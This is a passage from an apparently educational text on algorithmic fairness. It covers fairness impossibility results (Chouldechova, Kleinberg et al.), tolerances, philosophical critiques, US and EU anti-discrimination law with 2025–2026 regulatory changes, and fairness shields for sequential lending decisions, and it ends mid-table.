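ProPublica concluded from the error rates in the second and third rows that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both descriptions accurate. The error rates remained unequal at a stricter cutoff of 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

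*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. The mistake raised the overall share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorts the first and last rows of the table. It has little effect on the error rates.

### Chouldechova's identity

Arithmetic connects the two findings. Take $n$ people with base rate $p$. The program correctly flags $np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly flags $n(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$, where FPR is the false positive rate. *Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct, so the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

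$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the lender, and the agent denies everyone it flags as likely to default. In group $a$, 20% would default, and in group $b$, 50% would. The agent catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of its denials in each group are correct:

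| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Would default, and the agent denies | 160 | 400 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would repay, but the agent denies | 40 | 100 |
| Precision of denials | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |

A good borrower in group $b$ is four times as likely to be denied as one in group $a$. To lower group $b$'s wrongful denial rate to 5% while still denying 400 defaulters, the agent could deny only 25 good borrowers. The precision of its denials would then be 94% in group $b$ and 80% in group $a$.

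The same calculation shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. With the same precision and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the program would still have flagged about 27% of white defendants with no new arrest, compared with 45% of black defendants with no new arrest.

### Any two of the three criteria

The conflict extends to scores and to demographic parity. *Independence*, which is demographic parity for scores, requires both groups to have the same score distribution. *Separation*, which is equalized odds for scores, requires the distributions to match among people with the same true outcome. *Sufficiency*, like calibration, requires a given score to imply the same repayment rate in both groups. A yes-or-no decision counts as a score with two values. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, no two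 of these criteria can hold together except in degenerate cases. Each proof takes only a few lines. Below, $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of groups $a$ and $b$ who would repay.

*Independence and separation.* Suppose the agent approves a share $T$ of good borrowers and a share $F$ of bad ones, the same in both groups. Group $a$'s approval rate is then $F + p_a(T-F)$, and the gap between the groups is

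$$(p_a - p_b)(T - F).$$

For the earlier agent that satisfied equalized odds, the gap is $(0.8-0.5)(0.8-0.2)$, or 18 points. With unequal base rates, the gap is zero only if $T = F$, which means good borrowers are no more likely to be approved than bad ones. The same argument applies at every cutoff of a score, so the score cannot contain any information about repayment.

*Separation and sufficiency.* Let $f(s)$ be the share of people with score $s$ who repay, which sufficiency makes the same in both groups. The average of $f$ over everyone in a group is that group's repayment rate. Let $y$ be the average of $f$ among people who would repay and $x$ the average among those who would default. Separation makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups, so

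$$p_a = p_a y + (1-p_a)x \quad\text{and}\quad p_b = p_b y + (1-p_b)x.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $y - x = 1$. Since both numbers lie between 0 and 1, $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, so the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

No score satisfies both independence and sufficiency, not even a perfect or a constant one. Independence requires the average of $f$ to be the same in both groups, but sufficiency requires these averages to equal $p_a$ and $p_b$, which differ.

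These results do not always apply to weaker criteria. For example, equal precision is weaker than sufficiency because it covers only the people the agent approves, not those it denies. Suppose 80 of 100 people in group $a$ would repay a loan, compared with 50 of 100 in group $b$, and the agent approves 40 from each group, 36 of whom would repay. Approval rates and precision are equal, but 73% of the people denied in group $a$ would have repaid, compared with 23% in group $b$, so sufficiency fails. Equal precision can also hold alongside equal error rates if the agent approves nobody who would default, even if it denies many people who would repay.

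### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

The best-known result of this kind needs even less than separation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, describe each person by a set of features $\sigma$. A known share $p_\sigma$ of the people with those features belong to the positive class, such as those who will repay, and this share is the same in both groups. A *risk assignment* sorts people into bins by their features, possibly at random, and gives each bin a score between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns three conditions:

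- (A) Calibration within groups: in each bin, the expected share of each group's members who belong to the positive class equals the bin's score.
- (B) Balance for the negative class: people in the negative class have the same average score in both groups.
- (C) Balance for the positive class: people in the positive class have the same average score in both groups.

A risk assignment can satisfy all three only if perfect prediction is possible ($p_\sigma$ is 0 or 1 for every $\sigma$) or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof uses the two equations above, which describe lines that meet only at $x = 0$, $y = 1$.

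Assuming that $p_\sigma$ is known strengthens the theorem, because more data would then not remove the conflict. The result also covers scores assigned by people. Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version too, in which the data must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as the permitted errors in the three conditions shrink to zero.

### What a planner does with incompatible criteria

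If base rates differ between groups, a planner that must satisfy independence and sufficiency exactly has no permitted policy. Satisfying separation and sufficiency would require predicting every repayment perfectly, so in practice the planner has no permitted policy there either. In both cases, the failure to find a policy at least alerts the designer to a problem. With independence and separation, the planner does find permitted policies, but they all ignore creditworthiness. It can approve everyone, deny everyone or hold a lottery.

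Suppose the lender earns $300 on each good loan and loses $1,000 on each bad one. There are 100 applicants in each group, with repayment rates of 80% and 50%. Approving everyone would lose $31,000, so the most profitable permitted policy is to deny everyone. The software would report that it had found an optimal policy, and an inattentive designer might not notice that the policy rejects every applicant.

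A tolerance gives the planner a real choice again. Suppose the gaps in approval rates, in approvals of good borrowers and in approvals of bad borrowers may each be as large as a set number of points. The planner can use the recommendations of the earlier agent, which approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, and it can also randomise:

| Tolerance for each gap | Most profitable policy | Profit |
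|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Deny everyone | 0 |
| 5 points | Follow the agent for a random 45% of group $a$ and 51% of group $b$, and deny the rest | 7,889 |
| 18 points | Follow the agent for everyone | 17,200 |

With a tolerance of five points, the planner still denies about half of the applicants without looking at their applications. Smola and Smola prove a general limit on how well such a policy can tell good borrowers from bad ones. If the approval gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and each error-rate gap at most $\rho$, then in each group

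$$|T - F| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|}.$$

With five-point tolerances and a 30-point difference in base rates, the limit is 33 points, compared with 60 for the original agent. If the base rates differed by only ten points, the limit would be 100 points and would exclude nothing.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) argues that such tolerances make the impossibility results much less important in practice. The researchers listed combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, in whole percentages, and counted those that fell within a given tolerance of equality. With no tolerance, 3,640 combinations qualified, all for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, 199,314 qualified. With a tolerance of five points, many qualified even when base rates differed by nearly 20 points.

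Arithmetic allows these combinations of rates, but a lender may not have the data to build a model that achieves any of them. Bell and colleagues also looked for acceptable selections in five real datasets. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found acceptable selections of every size. They found none for a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the outcome was three times as common among rural students as among urban ones (27% and 9%). The search program used everyone's true outcome, so the experiment shows that a fair selection can exist but not that a lender could find it in advance.

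Tolerances work best when groups have similar base rates and predictions are accurate. The lender must also be able to justify the tolerance, since a five-point gap can affect thousands of people.

### Asking for less, or changing the situation

A designer can keep calibration while equalising only one of the two error rates. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that starts with the best calibrated score available for each group. In the group with fewer errors, it replaces the scores of a random share of members with the group's average. This keeps the scores calibrated and raises the group's error rate to match the other's. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated alternative does better, but they call the result unsatisfactory because it ignores information about people chosen at random. They suggest that it may be wiser to choose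 either calibration or equal error rates.

Enforcing even one fairness criterion can reduce accuracy. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves that if the best possible rule still makes errors in one group, equalising error rates limits performance for everybody. For example, if no rule can get below a 20% error rate in group $b$, any rule with equal error rates has an overall error rate of at least 20%, however easy group $a$ is to predict.

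A score and the decisions based on it can also satisfy different fairness criteria. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes work by Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), who give conditions under which a score can be calibrated while the decisions based on it have equal error rates. In lending, a score of 0.7 would then mean a 70% chance of repayment in either group, but the decisions would still violate sufficiency. The lender would generally need different cutoffs for the two groups to equalise error rates, so it would approve some people and deny others with the same chance of repaying.

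Penn and Patty question whether base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying taxes, and each person has a private cost of complying. The *stakes* $r$ are what a favourable decision is worth to a person. Compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from $F$ to $T$, so a person complies if the cost is at most $r(T-F)$. A designer can give every group the same $T$ and the same $F$, then adjust the stakes until the same share of each group complies. Base rates are then equal, so equal error rates and equal precision can hold together.

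The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. In one example, compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. If $r(T-F) = 1$ for both groups, 84% of the first group complies and 50% of the second. Equal compliance requires higher stakes for the second group, such as a larger reward. Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group's costs are uniformly higher in this way. For some other cost distributions, equal stakes are enough to produce equal compliance.

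The model does not apply when the relevant behaviour has already happened or people cannot change it. It therefore suits tax compliance better than a criminal record. Loans fall in between, because some borrowers choose not to repay and others lose their jobs and cannot.

### Is every criterion a requirement of fairness?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness, so violating this criterion is no loss. In Long's example, a caving trip is too dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organiser doesn't know anyone's height, so she excludes everyone with a long stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. She wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men who are short enough (a false positive rate of 50%) and 20 of the 100 women who are (20%), but she hasn't overestimated any man's height relative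 to a woman's. To equalise the rates, she would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are equally likely to be too tall.

Long also imagines that a high COMPAS score brings a cash benefit. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher cutoff for black defendants, so fewer of them would receive the money. He concludes that fairness depends on cutoffs that give proper weight to everyone's interests, and that with such cutoffs, fairness requires calibration but not equal false positive rates. He doesn't conclude that COMPAS is fair. Its data record arrests rather than crimes, so a difference in base rates may partly reflect how the police treat each group.

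The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar case using coins of known bias. In a simple version, 100 people in one room hold coins that land heads 60% of the time, and 100 people in another hold coins that land heads 40% of the time. A program reads the bias of each coin and predicts the more likely result. It predicts heads for everyone in the first room, so everyone there who gets tails is a false positive, and the false positive rate is 100%. The rate in the second room is 0% because the program never predicts heads there. Yet it is hard to see how the predictions are unfair to anyone.

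These examples are persuasive against requiring equal error rates in every case, but they do not show that error rates are irrelevant. Suppose a lender scores every applicant by their group's repayment rate, 80% for group $a$ and 50% for group $b$, and approves anyone with a score of at least 70%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, but the lender denies every good borrower in group $b$ and none in group $a$. The error rates are as unequal as in the coin example. No better prediction was possible with the coins, but the lender ignored information that would have identified the good borrowers. A large gap in error rates is therefore a reason to check whether the score leaves out useful information.

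Fairness may not always require calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, define unfairness as a kind of wrongful discrimination, which usually involves making members of a socially important group worse off. They describe a recommendation system whose uncalibrated scores make one group worse off, and a second case in which uncalibrated scores harm neither group because the error rates are equal. On their account, the same idea of fairness can require different statistical criteria in different situations. If so, a designer who faces two incompatible criteria should first ask how each would affect people, since one of them may be unnecessary.

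### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness if each criterion compares an average between two groups, such as the share of people approved or the average income. If the groups' data differ in any way, there is another average on which the groups differ, even if they match on every average on the list.

The proof represents the difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction and holds if that length is zero. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so the arrow can be perpendicular to all of them and still have nonzero length. A new criterion that measures along the arrow itself will detect the difference.

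Counting shows why such groups always exist. With ten criteria and applicants divided into twelve income bands, we can start with two identical groups and move people in one group between bands. Keeping all ten averages unchanged gives ten equations, and keeping the total at 100% gives an eleventh. The changes in the twelve bands are twelve unknowns, so some way of moving people satisfies every equation. The argument requires data that can take infinitely many values. For an application form with 30 yes-or-no questions, a finite list of criteria could cover every difference, but it might need about a billion of them.

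The theorem implies that a lender could confirm that two groups have equal approval rates at score cutoffs of 600 and 700, then find a large gap at 650.

However, the theorem is a claim about fairness only if every difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness. The criterion that fails may have nothing to do with the lender's decisions. If one group lives further north on average, "equal average latitude" fails even if the lender approves everyone and never looks at an address. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application. Their framework also excludes individual and causal definitions of fairness.

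A short list of criteria can also account for most of the difference between groups. Smola and Smola ranked possible criteria by how much of the variation in the data they capture. On COMPAS data, the top two left 10% of the squared difference between black and white defendants. Reaching 10% took 12 criteria for men and women in a standard income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white people in Californian census data.

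A finite list is enough once someone has decided which averages matter. If a rule limits only the gap in approval rates, a lender can show compliance by measuring that gap, however much its applicants differ in other ways.

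## Which fairness rule does the law require?

US law defines discrimination by two older ideas rather than by any of these criteria. *Unequal treatment*, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. *Unequal effect*, or disparate impact, means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Courts developed both mainly in employment cases, so suppose the lender also uses software to decide which applicants for a loan officer job get an interview.

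An unequal-treatment case is about the reason for a decision. If the software marks an applicant down for being a woman, the lender has broken the law even if it interviews women at a higher rate than men. Courts often consider whether the decision would have been different had she been a man, which resembles counterfactual fairness. A formula that bans protected attributes as inputs would not catch a manager who adds postcodes to screen out black applicants, because the violation, as with spoofing, depends on intent.

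### The three stages of an unequal-effect case

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. In 1991 Congress added the idea to the text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. A case now has three stages:

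1. *Disparity.* The person suing shows that a particular practice causes an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. *Business justification.* The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* The person suing shows that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would serve its needs with a smaller disparity.

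Only the disparity stage resembles a fairness metric, and even there the person suing has to show what caused the disparity. The whole structure is easy to write in defeasible logic: a disparity supports liability, a business justification overrides that support, and an available alternative overrides the justification. But no measurement can determine whether a test is a business necessity.

Searching for an alternative is closer to what a planner does. Suppose 80% of the people chosen by the lender's current software would do the job well, and a second program would lower that to 79% but halve the disparity. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers should use the less discriminatory of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid". Software can find the second program, but somebody has to decide whether a difference of one percentage point is small enough to meet that standard.

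### The four-fifths guideline

The 80% rule, also called the four-fifths rule, comes from the same guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted together. Under the EEOC's text (2024 edition), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender interviews 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is $45/60 = 0.75$, so it fails. As before, the ratio and the gap in percentage points can disagree:

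| Selection rates | Ratio | Gap | Evidence of adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 15 points | Generally yes |
| 5% and 3% | 0.60 | 2 points | Generally yes |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 17 points | Generally no |

The last row comes from Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. They doubt that a highly selective process, which affects far fewer people in this way, is the more serious threat to equal opportunity. The result also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. If the selection rates are 5% and 3%, the rejection rates are 95% and 97%, which are almost equal.

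Small samples make the ratio unreliable. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, a firm hires three of ten men and two of ten women, for a ratio of 0.67. Had it hired one more woman and one fewer man, the guideline would have indicated adverse impact against men. If 20 men and 20 women all have the same 50% chance of selection, the ratio still falls below four-fifths about 46% of the time. With 200 of each, this happens only 2 or 3% of the time. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the test can produce large errors in both directions.

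Courts therefore also use tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced the gap. These tests have the opposite weakness, because in large samples even a small gap can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times. Raghavan and Kim note that, with enough data, these tests will detect small differences that may not deserve legal action.

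Under the guideline, a smaller difference can count as an unequal effect if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. The guideline was only a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate, and courts treat a ratio below four-fifths as neither necessary nor sufficient for an unequal effect. A planner with the hard constraint "keep the ratio at 0.8 or above" could therefore reject lawful policies and accept unlawful ones.

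Raghavan and Kim also worry about developers tuning models to pass the test. Vendors often test a hiring model, remove the inputs that contribute most to the disparity, and repeat until the model passes. This may reduce the vendor's legal risk without revealing why the disparity arose. A vendor could also choose a cutoff at which the groups happen to pass at similar rates, even though the scores rank one group far below the other. If a manager then interviews people in order of score, the test doesn't measure the ranking that determines who is interviewed first.

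### What changed in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it US policy to eliminate unequal-effect liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. It gave the agencies responsible for fair lending and housing 45 days to review their pending cases, and directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on unequal effect.

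Several agencies then withdrew rules of their own:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed unequal effect from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.
- In June 2026 the Transportation Department did the same, as Claims Journal reported in *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July the Education Department followed, with immediate effect and without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
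- On 31 July the government's personnel office stopped referring to the 1978 guidelines in its own hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.
- In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

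The 1978 guidelines may be rescinded next. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two plans, one to rescind the interpretive parts, including the method for justifying a test, and one to end the record-keeping requirements. The agenda projected a final rule on the interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but these dates are estimates. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission went to the White House for review in October.

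These withdrawals matter more under Title VI than under Title VII. Title VI's ban on unequal effect exists only in agency regulations, so little of it remains when an agency deletes its regulation. The Supreme Court also held in 2001 that private parties cannot sue to enforce those regulations. Under Title VII, the three stages are in the statute, which only Congress can amend.

The law on loans is less certain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that includes unequal effect. Regulation B long recognised such claims, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to reverse this. In May 2026, fair housing groups sued over the Bureau's changes, according to ABC News. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court confirmed in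 2015 covers unequal effect.

### The government's case and its critics

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the Justice Department issued to the EEOC on 9 June, gives the fullest statement of the government's reasoning. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure others into doing so. According to the opinion, nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so if a disparity alone can lead to liability, an employer's safest course is to monitor and adjust the racial balance of its workforce.

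The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the exam's unequal effect. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was itself unlawful unequal treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a lawsuit.

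The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, but that Title VII can be upheld if courts use unequal effect only to detect likely intentional discrimination. This reading makes each stage of a case harder for the person suing, who must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. The employer needs only a rational business purpose. Tests, background checks and diploma requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. Any alternative must work equally well and cost no more. In the earlier example, the lender could probably keep its current software because the second program is one percentage point worse.

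Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, because its 1964 text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that the established rules push employers to make decisions based on race. They also describe unequal-effect law as one of the few safeguards that make employers examine automated hiring tools. The NWLC (2026), a women's rights organisation, argues that the threat of unequal-effect claims has led employers to adopt more rigorous selection standards.

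The government can cite the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, which warned that liability based solely on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions. But the government's reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost because of a diploma requirement and a general test. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion would now presume both to be job-related. The Office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That account of the facts is plausible, but the Court expressly said that good intent did not save the company.

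An employer faced with a disparity can drop a test that predicts little, which the law encourages, or start choosing people by race, which the law forbids. Part of the disagreement between the two sides is about which response is more common.

### What employers and lenders still have to do

The opinion does not bind courts, and job applicants can still sue under Title VII. According to National Law Review, employers would lose an accepted method for justifying a test if the 1978 guidelines disappeared. They would still have to justify their tests, but with less certainty about how.

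States and cities also have their own rules. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on discrimination to software and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether and how well the employer tested its software for bias. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer has to publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

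Neither California nor New York City sets a passing ratio. A New York employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the city's audit law, Local Law 144, but has also given a potential plaintiff useful evidence. The hard constraint that a designer can take from this law is procedural and has the same form as the identity rule. An employer may not use the tool unless an auditor has examined it within the past year.

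Both sets of rules concern jobs, but states can act against lenders too. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a 2.5 million dollar settlement with the student lender Earnest, over allegations that its automated underwriting had an unjustified unequal effect on black and Hispanic applicants. (Earnest did not admit wrongdoing.)

### Contextual judgement in the European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the 2000 directive on racial equality, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive applies to jobs and to services such as loans. It contains no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline.

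A British case shows how much room this leaves for judgment. Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said the figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. When the case returned to the House of Lords, a majority found that the gap had persisted long enough to count, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

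Sometimes the court barely uses statistics, and approval rates would not predict its ruling. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a car buyer, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and the neighbouring free-trade countries. The court found no discrimination based on ethnic origin, reasoning that a country of birth does not by itself establish a person's ethnic origin.

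*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) concludes from such cases that judges decide each time which groups to compare, which evidence to accept, how large a disadvantage has to be, and whether the aim justifies it. They often rely on common sense and the circumstances of the case. A developer who fixes these choices in advance for every decision is therefore not applying EU law, however good the metric is.

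They don't reject measurement. They propose that developers report *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, separately for people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the lender receives these applications:

| | Group $a$: applied | Group $a$: approved | Group $b$: applied | Group $b$: approved |
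|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| High income | 80 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 100 | 35 |

Overall, group $b$ makes up 65% of the denials and 35% of the approvals. But it makes up 80% of both among low-income applicants and 20% of both among high-income applicants, so the disparity disappears among people with similar incomes. The calculation cannot show whether income is a fair basis for comparison. If the lender had grouped applicants by postcode instead, the same calculation could have concealed discrimination.

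One reply is that their paper's title is too strong. A court has to make the final judgement, but software can still produce the evidence, as their own proposal assumes. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) offer a different reply in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, arguing that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination, for example when a program relies on a characteristic that is inseparable from a protected one. Direct discrimination is usually unlawful whatever its aim, so a judge has much less to weigh in those cases.

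A safety margin may not work for fairness rules as it does for the vague German rule on following distance. A larger distance satisfies every reading of that rule, but when base rates differ between groups, a policy that moves towards equal approval rates can move away from equal error rates, so there may be no policy that every court would accept.

### May an engineer correct a disparity?

Suppose the lender's interview software scores every applicant and selects those with at least 70, which produces the rates of 60% for men and 45% for women. Lowering the cutoff for women to 67 might raise their rate to 48%, exactly four-fifths of the men's rate. But this corrects the unequal effect by treating men and women unequally, because a woman with a score of 68 now gets an interview and a man with the same score does not.

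For US hiring tests, Congress resolved this conflict in 1991 by banning cutoff scores that differ by race, sex or other protected attributes. Regulation B likewise bars lenders from using race or sex in a credit-scoring system. A planner that equalises approval rates by using each applicant's race or sex is therefore likely to break the law, even if it satisfies its fairness constraint.

Other corrections are harder to classify:

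| Correction | Legal position in US hiring |
|---|---|
| Use a different cutoff for each group | Banned by statute since 1991 |
| Discard results after seeing which group did better | Unlawful under *Ricci* without a strong basis in evidence |
| Compare models by group before use, then apply one model to everyone | Disputed |
| Remove an input that does not predict performance | Usually lawful, since the reason has nothing to do with anyone's group |

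The disputed method uses group data only during development, so the finished model doesn't use an applicant's race or sex. Some scholars think this avoids the problem, and *Ricci* partly supports them: the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and regards even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, choosing the second interview program would be suspect if the reason were that more black applicants pass, but not if the reason were its lower cost.

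This is awkward for the developer, because an employer can lose an unequal-effect case at the third stage by refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and the developer has to compare results by group to find one. Measuring a disparity is much safer than acting on it automatically. The lender should also record its business reasons for the model it chooses.

Employers may sometimes go further. In 1979 and 1987 the Supreme Court allowed certain voluntary affirmative action plans to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs. Husch Blackwell notes that these decisions still stand, although the EEOC withdrew its guidance on such plans in June 2026 and the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undermined the decisions.

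EU law also permits some positive action, but the Court of Justice has objected to rules that apply it automatically. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose a man if reasons specific to him outweighed the priority for women. The second rule would also have been unlawful if it had been written as a hard constraint, with no room for such reasons.

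## Can fairness be enforced while decisions are being made?

A planner that handles one application at a time cannot enforce a limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates, because no single decision breaks it. The limit becomes enforceable if it covers a fixed number of applications, such as "Over the next 100 applications, the approval rates of groups $a$ and $b$ may differ by at most 20 percentage points." The trajectory is then the sequence of 100 applicants and decisions. Checking compliance requires four counts: the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group. Near the end, a single approval or denial can break the rule.

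A limit on counts differs from fairness in expectation, which requires a policy to approve both groups with the same probability. A policy that meets this requirement can still break a limit on counts by chance. *Algorithmic Fairness* compares decisions to coin tosses and distinguishes the average result of the tosses from the average bias of the coins and the bias of the latest coin. Counts measure only the results, so a lender with a biased coin can still meet the limit if something corrects the results along the way.

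### A shield that counts

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, describe a shield that makes such corrections to the output of any existing decision program. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the program's recommendation and the cost of reversing it, then issues the final decision. It does not receive the applicant's income or credit history, which affect the decision only through the recommendation and the cost. A designer could base the cost on the program's confidence, so that reversing an obvious decision has a higher cost than reversing a borderline one.

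The fairness limit is a hard constraint: every possible sequence must end with a gap of at most $\kappa$ after $T$ applicants. Cost is a soft constraint, so the designer wants the shield with the lowest expected total cost among those that always meet the limit. Software finds it by working backwards from the last applicant. Let $s$ be the four counts so far and $v(s)$ the lowest expected cost still to come. After $T$ applicants,

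$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gap is at most } \kappa, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At any earlier point, the next applicant belongs to group $g$ and arrives with recommendation $r$ and reversal cost $c$, with probability $\theta(g,r,c)$. Write $s_{\text{follow}}$ for the counts if the shield follows the recommendation and $s_{\text{reverse}}$ for the counts if it reverses it. Then

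$$v(s) = \sum_{g,r,c} \theta(g,r,c)\,\min\{\,v(s_{\text{follow}}),\; v(s_{\text{reverse}}) + c\,\}.$$

The shield picks the option with the smaller value. Counts with an infinite value correspond to the marked states in the shield for the identity rule, because once the lender reaches them, it can no longer guarantee that it will avoid a violation.

The counts also make the calculation fast. There are four possibilities for each applicant (two groups and two decisions), so 100 applicants can produce about $10^{60}$ different histories. But histories with the same counts have the same value, and there are only about 4.6 million combinations of counts for up to 100 applicants. The number of combinations grows with the fourth power of the horizon $T$, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially.

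The designer has to estimate $\theta$. A poor estimate makes interventions more expensive but does not weaken the fairness guarantee. Cano Córdoba adds that this holds provided the estimate gives some probability to every kind of applicant who can appear.

### Ten applicants and a limit of 0.2

Suppose the horizon is ten applicants and the permitted gap is 0.2, or 20 points. After nine applicants, the lender has approved 3 of 5 people from group $a$ and 1 of 4 from group $b$. These are the possible endings:

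| Last applicant | Decision | Rate for $a$ | Rate for $b$ | Gap |
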